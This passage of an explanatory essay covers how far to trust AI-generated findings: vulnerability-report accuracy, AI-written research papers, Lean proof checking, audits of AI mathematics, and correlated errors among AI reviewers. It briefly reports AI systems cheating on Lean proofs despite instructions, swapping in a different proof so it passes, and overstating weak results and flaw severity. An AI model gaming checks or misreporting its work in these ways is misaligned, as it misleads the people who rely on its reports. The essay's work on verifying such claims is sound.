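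"Confirmed" also means less than it might seem to, because Anthropic includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code that hardly anyone could reach. The company considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

All these figures concern flaws that a model reported finding. In the searches that Carlini and colleagues describe, a model could also report that no bug existed. The 94.2 percent figure doesn't show how often such a report is wrong, because the firms reviewed only candidate flaws. In the outage, (e) is a claim that something is absent, so even a perfect record on claims to have found something would not support it.

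### Real flaws with the wrong severity

A firm that reproduces a flaw confirms that the flaw exists, but the severity rating is a separate inference and needs its own track record. In Anthropic's May figures, 90.6 percent of the 1,752 candidates rated high or critical were real, but reviewers confirmed only 62.4 percent as both real and of high or critical severity.

The results Carlini and colleagues reported in April had looked much better. Their contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98 percent. Echo later compared the model's ratings of 27 published flaws with those from maintainers and independent scorers. According to Help Net Security, 14 of the 27 didn't match, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 of these. It had rated eight flaws critical, and the comparison supported only one of those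 ratings.

The dashboard helps reconcile the two results because it compares Claude's ratings of 1,868 flaws with the outside firms' ratings, level by level.

| Claude's rating | Flaws compared | Same rating from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |
| All | 1,868 | 1,643 (88%) |

Overall agreement was 88 percent, close to April's 89. The figure is that large mainly because most of the flaws were rated "high", a rating on which Claude and the firms nearly always agree. They agree only slightly more than half the time on the rating that would have an engineer fix a flaw the same night.

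Echo was therefore right that "critical" ratings need checking, though it found only one in eight upheld, compared with 56 percent on the dashboard. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, because if each of the eight ratings had a 56 percent chance of being upheld, the chance of one or none being upheld would be less than 2 percent. More likely, Echo compared Claude's ratings with those of different judges than the dashboard did. Anthropic says maintainers often apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Claude rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. The maintainers of Temporal Server changed one rating from "critical" to "low" because an attacker would already need privileged access. Echo is also a vendor in this market, and its 27 flaws were those published early in the programme.

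The dashboard may overstate how accurately Claude rates severity. In its comparison, the firms also rated as high or critical 96 percent of the flaws that Claude had put in those categories. In May, reviewers had done so for only 69 percent of such flaws that they confirmed were real (1,094 of 1,587). Claude's ratings may have improved. But the dashboard compares only the confirmed flaws on its disclosure list, fewer than a third of the total, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe ones. Flaws that a firm downgraded may therefore have been less likely to reach the list, which would leave those disagreements out of the comparison. The published figures don't show how much of the change this explains.

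Severity also has no reference standard like the laboratory's. An analyser's reading can be checked against a sample's known glucose concentration, but a firm and a maintainer can rate the same flaw differently without either being wrong. A company that uses the software wants to know how severe the flaw is on its own servers, which the firm, the maintainer and the model haven't seen. It could reasonably accept from the record that a reported flaw probably exists, and use the model's rating only as a rough guide to which flaw to examine first.

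### Good engineering, rejected research

Kirgis and colleagues found an even wider gap between two kinds of work by the same agents. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 for model use plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

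The agents wrote all the code, ran the experiments and produced two complete papers without human help, but the original researchers rejected both, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had come up with hypotheses close to the researchers' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. A reader could perhaps have accepted that the experiments ran and gave the reported numbers, but not the agents' conclusions.

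The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. Two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as high as 78 percent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The graders' reasons are better evidence than the number of failures. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the same faults appeared when the team repeated one of the projects with different software and another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

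Most other tests of AI research ability use tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up a training run. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. A high score gives an agent a track record on problems where success is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent will notice that its evidence is too thin. The condition about versions also applies to bad records. Opus 4.8's failures don't show that its successors will fail, but they are a reason to test those successors on similar questions, as Kirgis and colleagues plan to do.

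### A reliability rule for machine evidence

In the Navy crash case, the US Supreme Court focused on whether a report was trustworthy rather than on whether its conclusions were facts or opinions. American judges have since considered a more specific test for machines, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the requirements that Rule 702 sets for human expert testimony. The evidence would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafting committee's example, an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

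The last two requirements resemble the conditions for relying on a track record. Suppose the diagnostic system had been right on thousands of adults' scans, but the patient in the lawsuit was a child. The method might count as reliable in general, but the party offering the report would still have to show that the method was reliable for this patient. Currently, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the party usually has to show only that such a report is relevant and authentic.

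The draft rule exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that many commenters found the exemption vague and unnecessary, and that the committee's leaders were open to dropping it. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would make routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, harder to use. Other lawyers expected the rule to favour parties who could afford experts to examine complicated AI systems. The Justice Department thought existing rules already covered the problem.

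Rule 707 isn't in force, and it may never be. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on the rule for the time being. The committee had revised the text and planned to study it further. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at the committee's 15 October meeting in Boston struggled to say how "AI-generated" evidence differs from the output of ordinary software. According to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), by 3 November officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's project on AI rules.

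## Results that can be checked without repeating the reasoning

If an AI agent reports that 8,051 is not prime because it has the factors 83 and 97, a reviewer can confirm this by multiplying them. The reviewer does not need to know the agent's track record, and the check works even if the agent guessed the factors. Many results in mathematics and computing can be checked this way.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

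Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes twenty-three divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. When two primes have several hundred digits each, no known method can recover them from their product in a useful time on today's computers, yet a laptop can repeat the multiplication in well under a second.

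A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer, which lets a user check the answer without repeating the computation. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed such algorithms in 2011. Suppose a company wants to divide its servers between two buildings so that no server shares a building with its backup. If this is possible, the program returns a division, and anyone can confirm that it separates every server from its backup. If it is impossible, the program returns a ring with an odd number of servers, where each server's backup is the next one. The servers in the ring would have to alternate between the two buildings, which can't be done with an odd number.

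A certificate can therefore support a claim that something doesn't exist, which a search that finds nothing can't do by itself. But many such claims have no short certificate. With three buildings instead of two, no known method of proving impossibility always gives a short proof.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced a related idea, the *program checker*, in 1989. It takes a program's answer on one input and either accepts it or reports a fault, with a small and known chance of error. It doesn't show that the program will be right on the next input. A checker for a sorting program, for example, confirms that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, because an empty list would pass a test of order alone.

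A checker can also test a result by running the program again on questions the checker chooses. Suppose a program reports that two network diagrams are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to see which diagram the shuffled copy matches. If the two diagrams are the same, the copy gives no information about which one was picked, so the program will identify the right one only half the time. A few dozen rounds will almost certainly expose the mistake.

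*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains that this arrangement suits AI systems. If an AI system finds a certificate and a small trusted program checks it, the AI system's mistakes can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. The reviewer has to trust only the checker, which may be short enough to read in an afternoon.

### Freivalds's test of a matrix product

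A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and scientific programs spend much of their time multiplying large ones. Let the rows of *A* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of *B* be (5, 6) and (7, 8). An agent reports that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors without computing the product. The reviewer picks a random vector *r*, a list of 0s and 1s. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, then *Cr* equals *A*(*Br*). The reviewer works out *Br* first and then multiplies the result by *A*, so they never have to multiply two matrices together.

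With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8), and *A*(*Br*) is (1 × 6 + 2 × 8, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8), or (22, 50). But *Cr* is (22, 51), so the reported product is wrong. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the check doesn't detect the error because the column containing it is multiplied by zero. Of the two remaining vectors, only (1, 1) detects the error; (0, 0) does not.

No wrong product can escape more than half of the vectors. Let *D* be the difference *C* − *AB*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has an entry *d* that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the one in row *i*, which has the form

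*d* × *r*ⱼ + (terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ).

With the other entries of *r* fixed, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. A random vector therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent vectors all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. One round of Freivalds's test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications, so twenty rounds take 60*n*².

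| Rows and columns (*n*) | Multiplications to find the product | Multiplications for twenty rounds of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 240 |
| 60 | 216,000 | 216,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 60 million |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 6 billion |

For small matrices, the test saves no work over repeating the multiplication. For matrices with 10,000 rows, it takes about 1/167 of the work. Faster multiplication methods narrow the difference, but the work in every known method still grows faster than *n*², where *n* is the number of rows.

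The one-in-a-million bound holds for any wrong product, whatever caused the mistake, so the reviewer needs no information about the agent's past errors. It depends on the reviewer choosing the vectors at random after receiving the product, because an agent that knew the vectors could construct a wrong product that passed. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. Most scientific programs round their numbers, so a practical version of the check has to allow small differences and may miss a small error.

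Even a perfect test shows only that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. If the agent loaded last year's sales figures into *A* by mistake, the product will pass all twenty rounds.

### What Lean's acceptance establishes

A proof assistant extends this kind of checking to whole theorems. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing a proof this way was extremely tedious until recently. AI systems can now do much of the writing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, about 10,000 agents took about 88 hours to find the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

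When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, the definitions and any earlier results that the file imports. A reader should also check the file for gaps, because Lean lets an author leave a step unproved with the keyword "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes the claim in question. Software can search for both, and the search is worth running on an agent's work. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to.

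Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct. This seems right about the statement in the Lean file, but Lean did not check the 166-page paper that OpenAI had also published.

### The statement gap

Eigner and colleagues describe every such check as a chain of claim, artefact and verdict. The *claim* is what the author states. The *artefact* is what somebody runs, such as a Lean file or a statistical script. The *verdict* is what the tool returns, such as "proof accepted". A well-tested tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it doesn't compare the artefact with the claim. The *statement gap* is the possible difference between the two.

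One mistranslated word can lead Lean to accept a proof of a different statement from the one the author wrote. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. An author writes that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and an AI system translating the sentence into Lean writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts the proof because there are also infinitely many primes, but nobody has checked the author's statement.

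An artefact can also prove the author's theorem by a different argument. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the claim with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, including every number, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's argument. A referee who vouches for the written proof needs an artefact that is both.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to write the false proof in Lean, it returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof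 could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

An AI system judged only on whether Lean accepts its result keeps revising until something passes, which would explain the repair. Replacing a broken argument meets that standard as well as translating a good one does, and if the original proof is wrong, replacing the argument may be the only way to pass.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One step of the paper solves an equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper then bounds the size of the solution, written *N*⁻¹*F*. Let ‖*F*‖ᵣ be the largest value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different estimates:

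paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The constants *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ don't depend on *F*. The paper's estimate requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the solution, and the Lean estimate requires *m* + 5. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker and doesn't confirm the paper's.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series of waves with frequencies *k*. Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and every extra derivative of *F* shrinks it by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions the sum is finite if the terms shrink faster than 1/|*k*|², so four are enough. The Lean proof uses five, which makes the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴.

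In a second example, OpenAI's written proof bounds the effect of pressure, but the Lean file contains a different bound and a different argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, only about whether the Lean code translates it.

The missing derivative probably doesn't matter to a reader who wants only the final theorem, because the Lean proof apparently reaches it with the weaker estimate. But a mathematician who uses the paper's sharper, four-derivative estimate in another problem can't cite the Lean check as support for that estimate.

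A correct formal proof seems to give some evidence about whether the written proof is correct, although Bastounis and colleagues say it gives none. If a Lean file follows most of a paper but departs from it at two estimates, Lean has thoroughly checked the steps that match. A reader still has to find out which steps those are. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each discrepancy in about three minutes when the researchers asked about a specific passage, but confirming them by hand was slow.

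### Whether software can compare the claim with the artefact

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can confirm in general that a translation is faithful. They start from a definition that looks harmless. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. But no such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. A natural Lean translation of the definition uses a function that returns 0 when there is no smallest number. Lean then takes *r* to be 1 and accepts the equation, although the textbook's *r* is undefined.

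A careful translator would have refused, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always decide when to refuse. They show that no program can correctly determine whether the number exists for every definition of this form built from a polynomial with integer coefficients and at least ten variables. This remains true even if the program can look up the answer to the *halting problem*, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always answer that question. Informally, Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

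The theorem is about existence, and it applies to translation only if a translator must give a definite answer for every possible text. It doesn't apply to a translator that may return "undecided", or to one that writes "if such a number exists" into the Lean statement, though any proof would then establish only a conditional version of the author's sentence. Mathematicians can't settle every such definition either. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often translators go wrong on ordinary papers.

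In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book in which the project claimed to have formalised 56 percent of the target statements, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another found that the algebraic geometry the project had proved was exactly what Lean's shared library already contained. These are forum comments rather than a systematic audit, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived definitions.

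Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to decide whether the artefact matches the claim, and they propose ways to make this easier. The author fixes the wording of the claim before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace it with an easier one. Somebody then translates the artefact back into plain language, as literally as possible, and compares the result with the original wording. A reviewer can also change one assumption and run the check again. The polynomial theorem holds for *x* ≥ −1 but fails at *x* = −2, where the expression equals −9. If the Lean proof still passed after someone changed −1 to −2, the theorem in the file couldn't be the one the author meant.

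The mathematical version of the method was tried on an example with two claims. One claim was ambiguous, so it was split into two readings, and the tools refuted one and proved the other. The example explains the method well enough but provides very little evidence of how many mismatches the method would catch.

Checking that a Lean file proves a particular conclusion is much quicker than checking that it follows a whole written proof, which means comparing the two all the way through. A reader who wants only the conclusion can compare the final theorem, and the definitions it uses, with the claim. The rest of the file can be long and ugly without affecting this check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem itself takes one line to state.

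For Navier–Stokes, the statement to compare with is the official description of the prize problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result as a solution to that problem, and the company says it establishes statements C and D. The Next Web questioned whether the result qualifies, because OpenAI's fluid has an outside force acting on it. The official description allows a smooth outside force in both statements, so this doubt seems mistaken. The question was still sensible, and running the Lean proof could not have settled it.

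### How mathematicians have come to accept AI results

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published papers that already solved them. Bloom listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. A proof checker couldn't have settled the dispute, because it tests whether a proof is correct and the dispute was over whether the solutions were new.

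*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript, and the advertised achievement. Comparing the first two requires understanding what they mean mathematically. Whether a theorem is new and important depends on the literature, which no Lean file contains.

Mathematicians have to read the argument when there is no formal proof. In February 2026, eleven of them set a challenge called First Proof, consisting of ten minor theorems from their own research whose proofs they hadn't published. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the AI systems the organisers tried gave confident proofs of all ten, two of which were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

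OpenAI submitted its own attempts, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five, because the company had lost confidence in its attempt on the second problem after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's researchers had expert advice and strong reasons to check carefully, but they still misjudged at least one proof.

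Other mathematicians can also test a result by using it. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers by other researchers that the result inspired. Such papers give more support if they take the argument apart and rebuild it for a different problem, because their authors then have a good chance to notice a mistake. A paper that only quotes the conclusion inherits any mistake in it.

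### Auditing ten results

The ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 had several kinds of support. The company says that an internal version of Astra produced the arguments, that people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then formalised each result in Lean. OpenAI also took responsibility for the results' correctness, so readers can hold it to account.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed error of substance in any main theorem. That is weaker than a complete verification of all ten, because some assessments checked only part of an argument and two results had only one favourable assessment each. On the eighth result, about the volume of convex bodies, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another wanted major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error.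 Sienicki and Sienicki call that proof's status "verification incomplete" rather than average the two opinions.

Later papers support some of the results, at least in part. OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes with an infinite family of counterexamples. The mathematician Zhou independently found a pair, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Zhou is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof has a gap, but the infinite family still depends on OpenAI's argument. A result on the *closest vector problem*, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, has more direct support. OpenAI had shown that finding an answer within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the best is hard, and a later paper by Song improved this to nearly *n*^(1/8). Provided the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, anyone who accepts Song's theorem can accept OpenAI's without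 reading OpenAI's proof.

Inclusion in a reference work is much weaker evidence. Wolfram MathWorld added several of the results to its entries, but this doesn't show that anyone there checked the proofs.

The audit also clears up a report of a reversed inequality in the sixth result, which concerns repeated quantum games. An early assessment objected to a condition that says, roughly, that the average chance of *losing* one of the remaining rounds is above some threshold δ. In the assessment this had become the chance of *winning*. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning:

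1/(*n* − |*D*|) × Σ P(*W̅*ᵢ | *W*_D) > δ.

The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar from a formula. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and could even support a counterexample to it, but that formula wasn't in the paper. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset version.

A claim to have found a mistake also needs to be checked. Here, reading the printed page in the PDF settled it at once. The Lean certificate could not have done so, because the Lean proof might have avoided the disputed condition.

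### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Many mathematicians accepted the Navier–Stokes result before anyone had digested the paper. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave them confidence that the result was correct. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

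Their position is consistent. The Lean file gives them good reason to accept the conclusion, but it doesn't provide the new methods for studying fluids that many of them wanted from a solution.

The October 2026 release was harder for readers to check because most of its main results had no Lean proof. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in 372 families of related papers, while Retraction Watch counts 722. The three withdrawals would account for the difference. Eigner and colleagues also report that OpenAI warned in its repository of possible problems in the results without a Lean proof.

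A mathematician can rely on a formalised result after checking that its Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. The manuscript's intermediate results need a separate check, because the Lean file may prove different ones or do without them. If a result has no Lean proof, the mathematician can read the argument, find somebody who has read it, or state their own theorem as conditional on the result. First Proof is a reason not to base this choice on how convincing the manuscript looks.

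### Findings with no certificate

Eigner and colleagues think that, outside pure mathematics, validated tools can check identities and inequalities well, and simulations and statistical results partly. The tools can't check empirical claims that need comparison with the world. If a paper reports that a treatment worked with *p* < 0.05, a reviewer can rerun the script and get the same number, but that won't show whether the researchers excluded the patients they said they excluded, or whether the measurements were good.

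Software has a similar problem. Eigner and colleagues cite research in which a substantial share of AI-written programs that had passed a standard set of tests failed more thorough ones. Passing a test is good evidence that a program works on the inputs tested, but usually nobody has written down what the user wanted it to do on other inputs.

It may be possible to check only part of a finding without repeating the reasoning. If an AI system reports a "critical" security flaw and supplies an input that crashes the program, anyone can run the input to confirm that the flaw exists, but there is no comparable way to check that it is critical.

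Line (a) of the outage report comes closest to having a certificate. If the agent supplies the search command along with the number 412, the engineer can run it on the log and check the count in seconds. A certificate for (c), that the release caused the timeouts, would have to rule out every other cause, including causes that no log recorded. The agent can still make (c) easier to check, for example by listing the servers that never received the release and giving the command that counts the timeouts on each.

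If those servers were all healthy, (c) would be more likely, but the engineer couldn't quantify this the way a mathematician can with Freivalds's test. In that test, each random vector has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product, regardless of what the earlier vectors did. But ten healthy servers might all have been healthy for the same reason, such as carrying very little traffic that night, and checking an eleventh would then add almost no evidence.

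## What agreement between AI systems shows

An engineer who is unsure about (c), the finding that the release caused the timeouts, could ask a second AI system to review it. Agreement between the two systems can support the finding, but only weakly if both would have identified the release as the cause whatever the real cause was.

### The argument from coincidence

The philosopher Ian Hacking used microscopes to explain why agreement can be strong evidence. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he discussed small dark spots that biologists saw in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The spots might have been artefacts, produced by the instrument or the preparation of the sample. But a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light instead of electrons, showed spots in the same places. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated physical processes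 had produced the same false pattern.

The argument works only if the two methods wouldn't go wrong in the same way. Using different instruments doesn't guarantee this. If a stain leaves clots in a cell, two different microscopes can both show the clots.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when it is more specific. Hacking's microscopes showed many spots in the same positions, which two faulty images would be unlikely to do by chance. If two agents separately count 412 timeouts, unrelated miscounts are an unlikely explanation, because hundreds of other counts were plausible. Two reviewers who both approve (c) could easily agree by luck, because there were only two possible answers. Even matching counts can be wrong if both agents made the same error, such as counting every retry as a separate request.

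### Three approvals

Suppose 20 percent of an agent's findings are false, and a reviewing system catches 70 percent of the false ones and never rejects a true one. Out of 1,000 findings, 200 are false. The reviewing system approves 60 of these along with all 800 true findings, so 60 of the 860 approved findings, or about 7 percent, are false.

If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of false findings, and do so independently, all three approve only 2.7 percent of the false findings (0.3³). The chance that a finding approved by all three is false is about 0.7 percent. If the three always miss the same errors, the second and third approvals add no information, and the chance stays at 7 percent, as it was after the first approval.

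Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one error in five is invisible to every reviewer of this kind. To catch 70 percent overall, each reviewer must catch 87.5 percent of the other errors, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. If their misses on those other errors are independent, the share of false findings that *n* reviewers all approve is

*m* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ,

and the chance that a finding with *n* approvals is false is

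0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8).

| Approvals | Independent misses | One error in five invisible to all | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 4.80% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 4.76% | 7.0% |

When some errors are invisible to every reviewer, adding reviewers can't bring the chance that an accepted finding is false below 4.76 percent, because 40 of the 1,000 findings are false and pass every review. The reviewers' individual track records wouldn't show this, because each reviewer catches 70 percent of errors in all three columns. To detect the problem, someone has to compare which errors the reviewers miss.

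The example also assumes that reviewers never reject a true finding. If each reviewer independently rejected 10 percent of true findings, requiring three approvals would discard 27 percent of them.

### How often systems make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. To make a critical system safer, they sometimes have separate teams write the same program, then use the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to one specification. In a million tests, multiple programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

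Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

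Two models can share more wrong answers than random choice would predict because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Among the 38 models tested, pairs still tended to share more wrong answers than the adjusted baseline predicted.

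Statisticians can express such overlap as a number of independent votes. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors, their effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers (9 percent) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only 0.01 percent of unanimous answers would have been wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the 29 may be debatable.

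The newest models are more accurate but don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The three were therefore worth about 1.4 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1.8. In the example with invisible errors, two reviewers' misses correlate at 0.58, so that example isn't unusually pessimistic.

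The effective number describes how precisely a panel estimates an average, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. It matters most when people count votes as evidence, for example by treating ten judges' comparisons of two systems on 100 questions as if they were 1,000 separate observations. In one group of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, counting every vote separately made one system look significantly better in 79 percent of cases, against 52 percent when each question counted once.

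Errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Surprising events can make all forecasters wrong at once, but this affects people as well as AI systems. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

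### When a model reviews its own work

An AI judge can favour answers like its own without recognising who wrote them. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked other models' answers against its answers. Whenever the judge and another model made the same mistake, the wrong answer was marked as right. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

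*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared self-review with review by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. When it reviewed them in the same conversation, it found 28 percent of the errors on average. A repeated review found 23 percent. In a fresh session with only the finished work, it found 27 percent, so hiding the earlier conversation made little difference.

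GPT-5.4 found 38 to 40 percent of the 150 errors. One GPT-5.4 review and one review by a fresh Claude session together found 85, while two fresh Claude sessions found 64. If GPT-5.4 and Claude had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that also differs from Claude, found fewer errors than Claude did. The scoring may have disadvantaged Claude as well, because a program matched each review against a Korean-language list of errors, and most of the fresh Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

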